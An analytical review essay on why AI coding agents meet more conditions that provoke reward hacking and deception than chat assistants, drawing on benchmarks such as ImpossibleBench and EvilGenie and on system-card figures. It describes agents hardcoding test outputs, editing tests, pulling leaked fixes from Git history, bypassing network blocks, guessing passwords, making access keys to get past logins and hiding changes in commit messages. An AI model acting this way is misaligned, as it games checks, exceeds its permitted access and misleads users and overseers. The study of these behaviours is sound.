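# Why AI agents may meet more situations that provoke reward hacking and deception

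## How a misbehavior rate depends on what the model is asked to do

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done. Developers try to estimate how often this will happen before they release a model, and they publish the results, usually as percentages, in safety documents called system cards. These percentages depend on both the model and what people ask it to do, because some situations provoke cheating far more than others.

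People use the same models as chat assistants and as agents. A chat assistant answers a person's messages one at a time, while an agent works on a task by itself, perhaps for hours, writing code or operating other software. If agents encounter situations that provoke misbehavior more often than chat assistants do, the overall rate of misbehavior will rise as people hand more work to agents, even if the model doesn't change. An estimate based on past chat traffic will then be too low. Whether agents do encounter these situations more often is an empirical question with several parts, and separating them requires a few terms and a short formula.

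### Terms

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task, with little human input between steps. For example, a coding agent that receives a bug report opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back.

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the measure is meant to check. For example, an agent asked to write a sorting function might instead hardcode the outputs that pass the tests. Changing the tests is another common form. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a less obvious one, in which the tests passed only because the agent had made its own replacement for a missing piece of software. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rate on tests it can see and its pass rate on tests it cannot.

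Deception means telling the user something that the model's own record or reasoning shows to be false or misleading, such as reporting that all tests pass when the log shows that the agent never ran them. A model that gives a wrong date because its training data had the wrong date is inaccurate but not deceptive, since nothing in its record or reasoning contradicts the date. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception in nearly the same way, but its deception figures also include reward hacking. The two overlap in some cases. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking, but it is also a misleading account of what the model did. Where the distinction does not matter, "misbehavior" covers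 both.

A trigger is a condition in the task or its surroundings that makes misbehavior more likely, such as a test that no honest solution can pass. *AI Deception* (2025) uses the term "contextual triggers" for a necessary ingredient of deception, alongside incentives and capabilities. A capable model with bad incentives does not deceive until a trigger is present. Even a harmless change in what users expect or how they evaluate the work can be enough, without any adversary involved. In that account, triggers lower the expected penalty for deceiving, as a gap in oversight does. Many of the triggers that agents meet seem instead to make honest success difficult or impossible.

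A turn is one reply by the model, and a session is a whole conversation or agent run, which may hold many turns and tool calls. A user who asks a question and then two follow-ups gets three turns in one session. A misbehavior rate depends on the unit used to count it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chat model. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is the rate that concerns users because responses are what they receive. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, count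 misbehavior per 100,000 turns and draw their turns uniformly from real traffic, so a twenty-turn conversation has twenty times as much chance of entering the sample as a single question.

### Why a failure rate from a hard test set is not a rate for ordinary use

An adversarially selected test set consists of prompts that testers chose because they are likely to make a model fail. Testers use such prompts because ordinary ones produce so few failures that each teaches them little. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe building scenarios at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. They typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions and had to rework the scenarios until some appeared. The misbehavior rate on such a test therefore depends partly on how strongly its builders designed it to provoke misbehavior.

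The same model can have very different deception rates on different tasks, so no single rate describes the model as a whole. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of a large sample of production traffic and in 5.4% of adversarially chosen production prompts. The rate was 25.6% on coding tasks that OpenAI had deliberately made impossible, and 88.8% when the prompt asked about images that OpenAI had removed and also set a strict output format, such as a single integer.

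From GPT-5.1 to its successor, GPT-5.2, the misbehavior rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in production traffic but rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on the coding tasks. OpenAI considered part of that rise arguably benign, because on some tasks GPT-5.2 tended to write a missing codebase from scratch in a good-faith attempt to comply. Even so, a model can improve on average traffic while getting worse on a kind of task that is rare in that traffic, and the change will barely show in the average rate until such tasks become common.

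Figures from Williams and colleagues suggest that no fixed discount, such as dividing by a hundred, converts test-set rates into production rates. The figures cover disallowed content, which is a different kind of failure from reward hacking and deception, but OpenAI has both test-set and production rates for it. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, roughly 60 times its rate per turn in production. For graphic violence it failed on 16.9%, more than 1,200 times its production rate. Test-set rates also don't reliably show whether the production rate rises or falls from one model to the next. In 13 cases the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, and the rate on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the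 test-set rate stayed at zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that error rates on its challenging prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". It gives a separate forecast for ordinary use, for example 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar caveat on its test of deception in coding, whose tasks OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty.

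In the examples so far, hard tests overstate the ordinary rate of misbehavior, but Kaur shows that a test can also understate it. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of prompts in real use. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate under Q but not under P, because the failures may all come from prompts that are very rare in Q but common in P. For example, a model that cheats on every impossible coding task could get a perfect score on a suite of single chat questions. Estimating the rate under P from the test therefore requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real chat queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The real queries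 represent ordinary chat, however, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts match real attacks.

The standard way to correct a misbehavior rate for the mix of tasks in real use is to weight the test items. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026), though not about language models, gives the general rule that each item's weight should be how common that kind of item is in deployment divided by how common it is in the test set. Suppose half of a test set is impossible coding tasks, on which a model misbehaves 40% of the time, and the model misbehaves 0.2% of the time on the other half. The raw rate is 20.1%. If impossible coding tasks make up only 1% of real use, each of them gets a weight of 0.02 (1% divided by 50%), each of the other items gets 1.98 (99% divided by 50%), and the corrected rate is about 0.6%.

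Weighting works only if the test includes items of every kind that matters, since no weight can make up for a missing kind. It also requires knowing each kind's share of real use, which changes. Williams and colleagues partly avoid the first requirement by using past real conversations instead of an artificial test set. In their method, deployment simulation, they take the opening part of each conversation, have a new model write the next reply, and grade that reply. Each kind of use then appears in the same proportion as in the sampled traffic. They state that the resulting forecasts are conditional on that traffic.

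### Three factors

A coarser form of weighting is enough for comparing chat with agents. It sorts use into kinds and gives each kind three numbers:

overall rate = sum over kinds of use of (usage weight × trigger frequency × response rate)

A task type's usage weight is its share of all use. Its trigger frequency is the share of its tasks that contain a trigger, and its response rate is the share of those containing a trigger in which the model misbehaves. Only the response rate describes the model, and even that depends on which triggers the tasks contain.

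The formula's assumptions that a task holds at most one trigger and that a model never misbehaves without one are not quite true. OpenAI's missing-image test in effect combined two triggers when it added a strict output format. GPT-5.2 answered deceptively 54% of the time with lenient output requirements and 88.8% with strict ones, while GPT-5.1 did so about 34% of the time in both conditions. A second trigger can therefore raise the rate a lot for one model and not for another, and the formula doesn't account for this difference. A background rate for each kind of use could be added to cover misbehavior without a trigger. Omitting it matters little if the rate is small, but if chat assistants often mislead people for no visible reason, the formula will exaggerate the contrast with agents.

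An invented example shows what the formula does.

| Kind of use | Trigger frequency | Response rate | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Agentic | 10% | 20% | 2% |

If a model misbehaves in 2% of agentic tasks and 0.1% of chats, and 5% of its use is agentic, its overall misbehavior rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.195%. If agentic use grows to 40%, the overall rate becomes 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or 0.86%. The rate more than quadruples even though the model hasn't changed. A forecaster who had measured both misbehavior rates perfectly but kept the old usage shares would still have predicted 0.195%.

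Even at a 5% share, agents account for slightly more than half of the misbehavior in this example. The increase in the overall rate depends little on the assumption that the model responds to triggers more readily when it works as an agent. If the response rate were 10% in both kinds of use, the overall rate would still rise from 0.145% to 0.46%, purely because agentic tasks contain triggers more often.

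The real numbers may be very different from these. The claim that a shift toward agents raises the rate of misbehavior depends on three premises, any of which could be false: agentic tasks contain triggers more often than chat tasks do, models respond to those triggers by misbehaving, and agentic use is a growing share of all use. If models rarely responded that way, even common triggers would cause little misbehavior. The overall rate would also stay the same if the agentic share did not grow, even if agents misbehaved often.

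How models respond to their surroundings is the easiest of these to study by experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 conditions independently across 11 scenarios and 23 models, and estimated how much each condition changed the odds of unsanctioned behavior. This category is broader than misbehavior and includes, for example, suppressing a message the user ought to see. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, and telling it to act independently or to consult humans. The researchers trust these relative effects more than absolute rates, because an absolute rate depends on how far the designers went to get any misbehavior at all. Relative effects can be misleading too. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the rate will tend to fall through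 regression to the mean, even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by tuning their scenarios on random combinations of conditions.

Trigger frequency is the least measured of the three factors. A company can get a usage weight by counting how much of its traffic comes through a coding agent. Researchers can measure a response rate by planting a trigger in every test task, but such a test doesn't show how common triggers are outside it. A misbehavior rate measured in real traffic is trigger frequency multiplied by response rate, and separating the two takes guesswork. If GPT-5.2 deceived users in 1.6% of traffic, and if ordinary triggers provoked it as strongly as OpenAI's impossible coding tasks did, then about 6% of that traffic held a trigger. If ordinary triggers were milder and drew deception only 5% of the time, the same 1.6% would mean that about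 a third of the traffic held one. To narrow that range, someone would have to go through a sample of real tasks and check whether the model could have finished each one honestly.

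## Coding agents work against automated checks

A person usually reads a chat assistant's answer and judges whether it is good, but a coding agent's work often goes to an automated check, such as a test suite, which reports only whether the code passed. The agent can usually run the check repeatedly, and can often read or change it.

### How a coding task makes shortcuts available

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a software project. It gets a description of the bug and a copy of the code, which it edits until the project's tests pass. The tests try only certain inputs, so code can pass them without fixing the bug. An agent that can read the tests can hardcode the outputs they expect, and one that can edit the tests can weaken or delete them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes both easy, observed explicit reward hacking by commercial coding agents.

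An agent can also read a check to learn how little it has to do to pass. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked models to summarize several articles and told them which script would grade the results. One article's file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the script, saw that it checked only the format of each answer, and invented a summary of the missing article.

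In other cases the agent can find an existing answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, and instead used a Git command to display the Django developers' own fix. In another task the model copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports an agent that installed a newer version of the package it was repairing and read the fix there. Each of these shortcuts takes a few commands, while working out the fix may require reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

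A request for help wording a difficult email gives a chat assistant no test, grading script or stored answer to exploit. The model can still flatter the user, but it has no pass or fail result to work toward. When a simple question comes with a visible scoring rule, models exploit that too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight test environments, five of which involved no coding, and every frontier model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of them. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Average rates were highest in three environments: a set of easy coding problems with one wrong test, a sales job with a quota, and multiple-choice questions where the prompt revealed that a particular wrong answer would score well.

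The models are from 2025, so the ranking is dated. But the results suggest that a visible target is enough for models to cheat, even on tasks without code. Coding may differ mainly in trigger frequency, because such a target is present more often. Training also gives a reason to expect a higher response rate in coding.

### How training can teach the shortcut

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt a task several times, run tests on each attempt, and adjust the model to make what it did in the passing attempts more likely. The adjustment is the same whether the model repaired the code or copied the answer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) points out that a test suite rewards the wrong behavior when it accepts a wrong fix.

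Many training tasks come from real bugs that programmers fixed years ago. To build one, a developer copies the project's repository and resets it to the commit (Git's term for a recorded change) just before the fix. Resetting doesn't delete the later commits, so the fix stays on the disk unless the developer removes them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that tended to look at those commits when it trained on tasks that still contained them.

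Agents with network access may still download commits that developers have removed from a repository. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the links and labels that agents usually use to find later commits. But according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents in the later stages of training reconnected the repository to GitHub, the website that hosts the original project, or downloaded its history with other tools. The developers couldn't cut off the network because agents need it for legitimate work such as installing packages. Instead, they blocked any command that combined a repository link with a download tool. When they read transcripts afterward, they found that the behavior had effectively stopped.

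*MiMo-V2.6* used an agent whose only job was to find exploits in the training tasks. The agent kept finding new exploits after each round of cleaning, and the developers repeated the process until it found none. In the final training run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged over models, it rose by 43% in environments without coding and by 301% in those with coding. The training had included coding problems, so this pattern is consistent with models learning the habit there and carrying it into similar tasks. But part of the increase occurred because some models could make little progress on the more complicated environments before the training, and so could not cheat on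 them either.

A more direct test is to reward a model for hacking and see whether the hacking spreads to other tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) did this with the open model gpt-oss-20b on hackable coding tasks, then measured hacking on different ones. Earlier training meant to give the model a good character did not prevent it. Results vary by model family, however. The nonprofit lab EleutherAI reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than it expected. It suspects that hacking learned on one coding problem tends not to carry over to another in Qwen 3 models, but does so much more readily in the GPT-OSS family.

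When the habit does carry over, it is most likely to appear in coding agents. A coding agent at work gets a repository, a bug report and some tests, which is nearly what it got in training, whereas a chat about a difficult email looks nothing like those training tasks.

### Searching for answers that are not there

If models have learned to look for a leaked answer, they should sometimes look even when there is none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects (the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM) and ran each model three times per task. The models had to propose a fix, and could read files but not change them. Gui had deleted all later commits and blocked the network.

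Gui sorted the attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity. The least severe was looking for the later fix in other branches of the repository or online. The next was searching Git's internal storage for deleted commits. The most severe was searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. Gui counted listing the project's full history and remembering the fix from training as honest work.

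Nearly every model made such attempts, typically after an honest effort had stalled. There were only two tasks on which none of the eight models in Gui's main comparison did so, and both were trivial: correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format. Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's score varied over repeated runs. Seven of the eight models searched for the answer on an LLVM task with a standard deviation of 1.025, six on an FFmpeg task at 0.845, and two on another LLVM task at 0.698. Scores vary little on tasks that models always fail, as they do on tasks that models always solve, so the trend may not extend to tasks that models always fail.

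The models also differed a lot. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 had one recorded hit, for inspecting installed packages on a task about a build failure. Gui considers that ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, had only that same hit across all 20 tasks. Gui did not test GPT models, because they were incompatible with the test software.

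Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. The categories are also broad, and the most severe one includes listing the installed libraries, which an engineer might do for good reasons. Some models also seem to have searched because they recognized a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working on a Linux networking bug, reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole repository and that the fix might still be in it. A model that believed it was working for a real customer would have less reason to expect the fix to be there.

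Gui concludes that the searching is a shortcut the models learned in leaky training environments. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, since Gui did not vary how the models were trained. MiMo V2.6 Flash is harder to explain this way, because it attempted such searches on several tasks even though its developers had worked hard to clean its training environments. One possible reason is that they withdrew the reward only when a solution depended on a leaked answer, so an agent that searched, found nothing and then solved the task honestly may have kept its reward.

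A larger audit, *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), found the same persistence. It ran three open models on two coding benchmarks and had a panel of other models read the transcripts. With default instructions, the agents attempted a shortcut in 55.5% to 91.0% of runs, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they had network access. Cutting off the network barely changed how often they tried. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted a shortcut in 56.6% of its offline runs and never succeeded.

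### How much the shortcuts raise scores

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of past software problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. The model mostly found the fix on the public web, and in 9% of all runs it took the fix from the Git history.

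Cursor then ran several models in a stricter harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the tests). This harness hid the project's history and allowed network access only to install packages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, the scores changed as follows.

| Model (effort setting) | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap in points |
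|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |

The gap grows with each new version of Opus but not from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Both GPT models have smaller gaps than the newest Opus model but larger gaps than Opus 4.6. The gap changes less consistently with effort. For Opus 4.8, it was 5.2 points at the low setting, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at max. On SWE-bench Pro, the gap was larger for Opus 4.8 (14.1 points) and Composer 2.5 (20.7 points), but for Opus 4.6 it was again less than a point.

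Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, and it recommends private benchmarks such as its own. However, the largest gap it reports on SWE-bench Pro is for its own model, which makes a biased comparison less likely.

A model can cheat more often than the drop in its score suggests. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness, so if it looked up 63% of those solutions, it did so in about 55% of all runs. Its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look up solutions, so it could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself. This is what we would expect if a model takes the shortcut because it takes less work, and it means that difficulty is not the only trigger for cheating.

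Gui saw almost no hacking attempts from Opus 4.8 and inferred that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's results contradict this. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, and Gui's agents had no network access, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The instructions may explain part of it, since Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Results for Opus 4.6 also vary between studies. It gained almost nothing from open access in Cursor's study, but the evaluation group METR found that it tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another coding benchmark (cited in Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

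### How far this carries over to ordinary work

Most of the cheating in these studies is looking up an existing fix, which is often the right thing to do at work. If a library's maintainers have already fixed a bug, a developer would usually want the agent to find and use their fix. Jain accepts that broad access to the web and to a project's history can be a legitimate part of a task.

Ludwig and colleagues' default instructions neither allowed nor prohibited looking up solutions. When they told the agents to use only the repository provided and listed the forbidden sources, attempts fell to between 0.9% and 14.2% of runs. Much of the original rate therefore seems to reflect the lack of a stated rule more than a willingness to break one. Vaguer instructions may be less effective. Rogero reproduces 2025 figures from METR in which the rate of reward hacking was still 80% with "Please do not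 cheat" added to the prompt.

An agent repairing real software also usually can't look up how someone else later fixed the same problem, as NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its account of cheating in agent evaluations. A bug in a company's private code, for example, has no published solution. The high rates at which agents retrieve answers on benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how often they cheat when working for users.

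Agents could tamper with tests in any project that has them, and public code gives some evidence about whether they do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) studied 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes that developers review before accepting them) in 391 Java projects. Among pull requests of similar size in the same project, those involving an agent had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting existing tests and 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying them. They also added new tests more often.

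This is evidence that agents don't routinely delete tests that stand in their way. But the study covers only changes that developers accepted, so it misses any tampering that reviewers caught and rejected. It also doesn't distinguish an honest edit to a test from one that weakens it.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to projects in three other languages. Coding agents were more likely to modify tests and to add mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of the real program. Mocks are a standard technique, but a test that uses too many can pass without running the code it is supposed to check. Milanese and colleagues found that comparisons across projects can mislead because projects that use agents heavily differ from those that don't. This may explain some of the disagreement.

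Many real code changes have no useful automated check. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests on 1,664 accepted Python pull requests by agents. In 64.8% of them, the tests did not execute any line the agent had changed. Those tests gave the agent little to game, but they also gave the user no protection, because a true report that all tests passed would not show whether the new code worked. In the median Java pull request, the tests covered 71.1% of the changed lines. Benchmarks build a check that can provoke gaming into every task, but only some real tasks have one, and the share depends on the language and the project.

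Coding also leaves better evidence of cheating than chat does. A deleted test appears in the list of changes, and the agent's commands are in its log. *EvilGenie* found that a language model reading the agent's work was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests added little. Developers can also restore the original tests before the final check, as in *Maco-RL*, so the agent gains nothing by editing them. A misleading answer in a chat may leave no such trace, especially if the user can't check the facts. Part of any measured difference in cheating between coding agents and chat assistants could therefore arise because the agents are easier to catch.

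## Assignments that are impossible or underspecified

When an agent can pass its tests honestly, cheating only saves it effort. When it can't, cheating may be the only way to finish.

A task is impossible when the agent can't honestly meet the stated condition for success. For example, the tests may pass only if the answer is wrong, or the work may require a login password that nobody supplied. A task is underspecified when the request can be read in several ways and the easiest one to satisfy may not be the one the user meant. A request to make a web page load faster, for instance, doesn't specify whether the agent may remove some content.

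An agent given an impossible task can report the problem, find a dishonest way to meet the task's success condition, or falsely claim to have met it. An agent given an underspecified task can take the easiest reading and call the job done. Its report may be true under that reading, so the report is deceptive only if the agent's own record shows it knew the user meant something else.

### Why agents don't always stop and report the problem

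Reporting that an assignment is impossible or underspecified is often the most useful thing an agent can do, but training may not reward it. If the automated check gives credit only for success, a guess that works one time in a hundred scores higher on average than an honest report, so reinforcement learning makes guessing more likely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes such a case. Some of the model's training tasks involved operating a computer through the screen, and a small fraction of those opened on a login page but provided no password. The training ended up rewarding attempts to guess common passwords, such as "admin123", and sometimes more extreme steps, such as creating new access keys to get around the login. Anthropic then tested its models on login pages in other environments that had not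 had this fault in training. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs.

An agent may also lose something by stopping. In an experiment from *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to cut the time a dashboard took to draw its charts from about 250 milliseconds to under 150. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave its pull request as a draft. The task was hard but possible, and most models succeeded in about a third of their attempts.

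In one run, the model got the time down to 224 milliseconds without changing the charts. It also found a way to reach 143 milliseconds, but the output then matched the original only 7.7% of the time. The target was difficult, and admitting failure would have meant discarding a real improvement, so the model had a reason to cheat. It justified doing so by reasoning that the instructions did not explicitly require the charts to stay the same and that the automated pipeline would not check them. It marked the faster version as ready and did not mention in its commit message that the charts had changed. This behavior occurred in only two of 77 runs.

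### ImpossibleBench

Researchers usually need a person or another model to judge whether a solution is legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using coding tasks that no legitimate solution can pass. It starts with 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses past problems in real software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style programming problems.

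The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. In the one-off version, it changed one expected value so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the conflicting version, it kept the correct test and added another that required a different result for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran both the known correct fix and the unmodified code against the altered tests, and discarded any task where either passed.

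The researchers also told the models to prioritize the written description over the tests and not to modify the tests. A correct solution therefore fails, and a model can pass only by violating the description or changing the tests, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. On the conflicting tasks, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. For example, GPT-5 once passed two contradictory comparisons by creating an object that counted as equal to any text.

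These models date from 2025, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments on what raises or lowers the rates may remain more relevant.

The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, this prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% under looser wording to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where the rate fell from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Opus 4.1.

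In the standard setup, a model that had identified the flaw still had to keep going for a fixed number of turns. When the researchers let models end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore depended on having no accepted way to stop.

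Letting models submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the same tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

Most models cheated more on LiveCodeBench when they could run commands and edit files than in the simpler setup, where they had no tools and just submitted code in reply to messages, much as in a chat. The results were mixed, though, and o3 was the main exception. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models cheat more with tools because they do most of their later training with them. If so, the same trigger may lead a model to cheat more often when it works as an agent.

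OpenAI's missing-image test also suggests that having a way to stop reduces deception, at least for GPT-5.2. The strict output format, which raised that model's deception rate, left no room to say that the image was missing.

Every pass on ImpossibleBench breaks the researchers' instructions, but not every pass is clearly bad for the user. *EvilGenie* points out that many passes came from correcting a wrong test, which a user might want. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 disobeyed without deceiving anyone when it reversed a faulty test and left a comment in the code explaining why the original could not be right. Opus 4.1 was more misleading on a task that required replacing outdated option names in Django. The altered test still favored an old name, so the model wrote code that did too, and justified this as "backward compatibility". Another model checking for cheating accepted the excuse.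 ImpossibleBench counts both cases as cheating and doesn't measure how often a model's final report misleads the user. It also misses models that try to cheat and fail.

### Results from newer models

Developers have since tested newer models with their own impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following hacking rates with and without an instruction not to hack.

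| Impossible tasks | Model | No such instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better in every condition, but it still hacked more than a third of the impossible coding problems when nobody told it not to. The instruction also didn't help Opus 4.6 on the screen-based tasks. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 was deceptive on impossible coding tasks more often than GPT-5.1. The companies use different tasks and count different behaviors, so their rates can't be compared with each other or with those from ImpossibleBench.

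The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible by misconfiguring it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how a model taking the test wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Every model in AISI's analysis of its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models were not consistently more or less likely to do so.

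General safety audits may miss how models behave when given impossible tasks. Anthropic lists such tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated audit, because models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox (the closed environment they run in) when they can't do a task inside it.

### Tasks with more than one reading

*EvilGenie* used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nine of which turned out to have faulty tests. It calls these nine "ambiguous" and reports them separately from the other 145. In the table, reward hacking includes hardcoding answers and tampering with the testing files.

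| Agent (model) | 145 unambiguous problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 (0.7%) | 2 (22.2%) |

All three agents hacked a far larger share of the ambiguous problems, but nine problems are too few to measure the rates precisely. Codex hacked four of the nine, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 73%.

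The nine problems also mix the two conditions. Some have several valid answers, but the tests accept only one. An agent might honestly work out which one if it follows a rule, such as being first in alphabetical order, but if the choice is arbitrary, the problem is practically impossible to solve without cheating. In other problems, a test contradicts the description. The results therefore don't show how much ambiguity alone contributes.

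The rates are still much higher than on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 with tools cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 with tools about 5%. *EvilGenie* suggests that models are more willing to hardcode a valid answer that differs from their own than to hardcode a wrong one. ImpossibleBench also used a strict prompt that told models to stop if they found a flawed test, which may explain part of the gap.

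A task can have a clear goal without making clear how the agent may reach it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this ambiguity may be unavoidable, because an instruction in ordinary language can't list every action it permits or forbids. To study this ambiguity, they built Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games in which the model also had access to a file system with planted ways to cheat. In some games a file contained the answer, and in others the source code revealed a bug the model could exploit. The prompt told the model to follow the rules of the game but not whether it could look at other files.

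On average, the 12 models read the hidden answer in 12.7% of runs and exploited the bug in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never read the answer but exploited the bug in 28% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the answer in 1.8% and exploited the bug in 36%. The bugs may be more tempting because the game accepts the illegal move. For example, one version of Tower of Hanoi lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. But a model can also make such a move by mistake, so some of these cases may not be cheating.

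When Roth and colleagues explicitly prohibited hacking, all five models they tested hacked less, but some still broke the rule. Ludwig and colleagues found much the same with coding agents.

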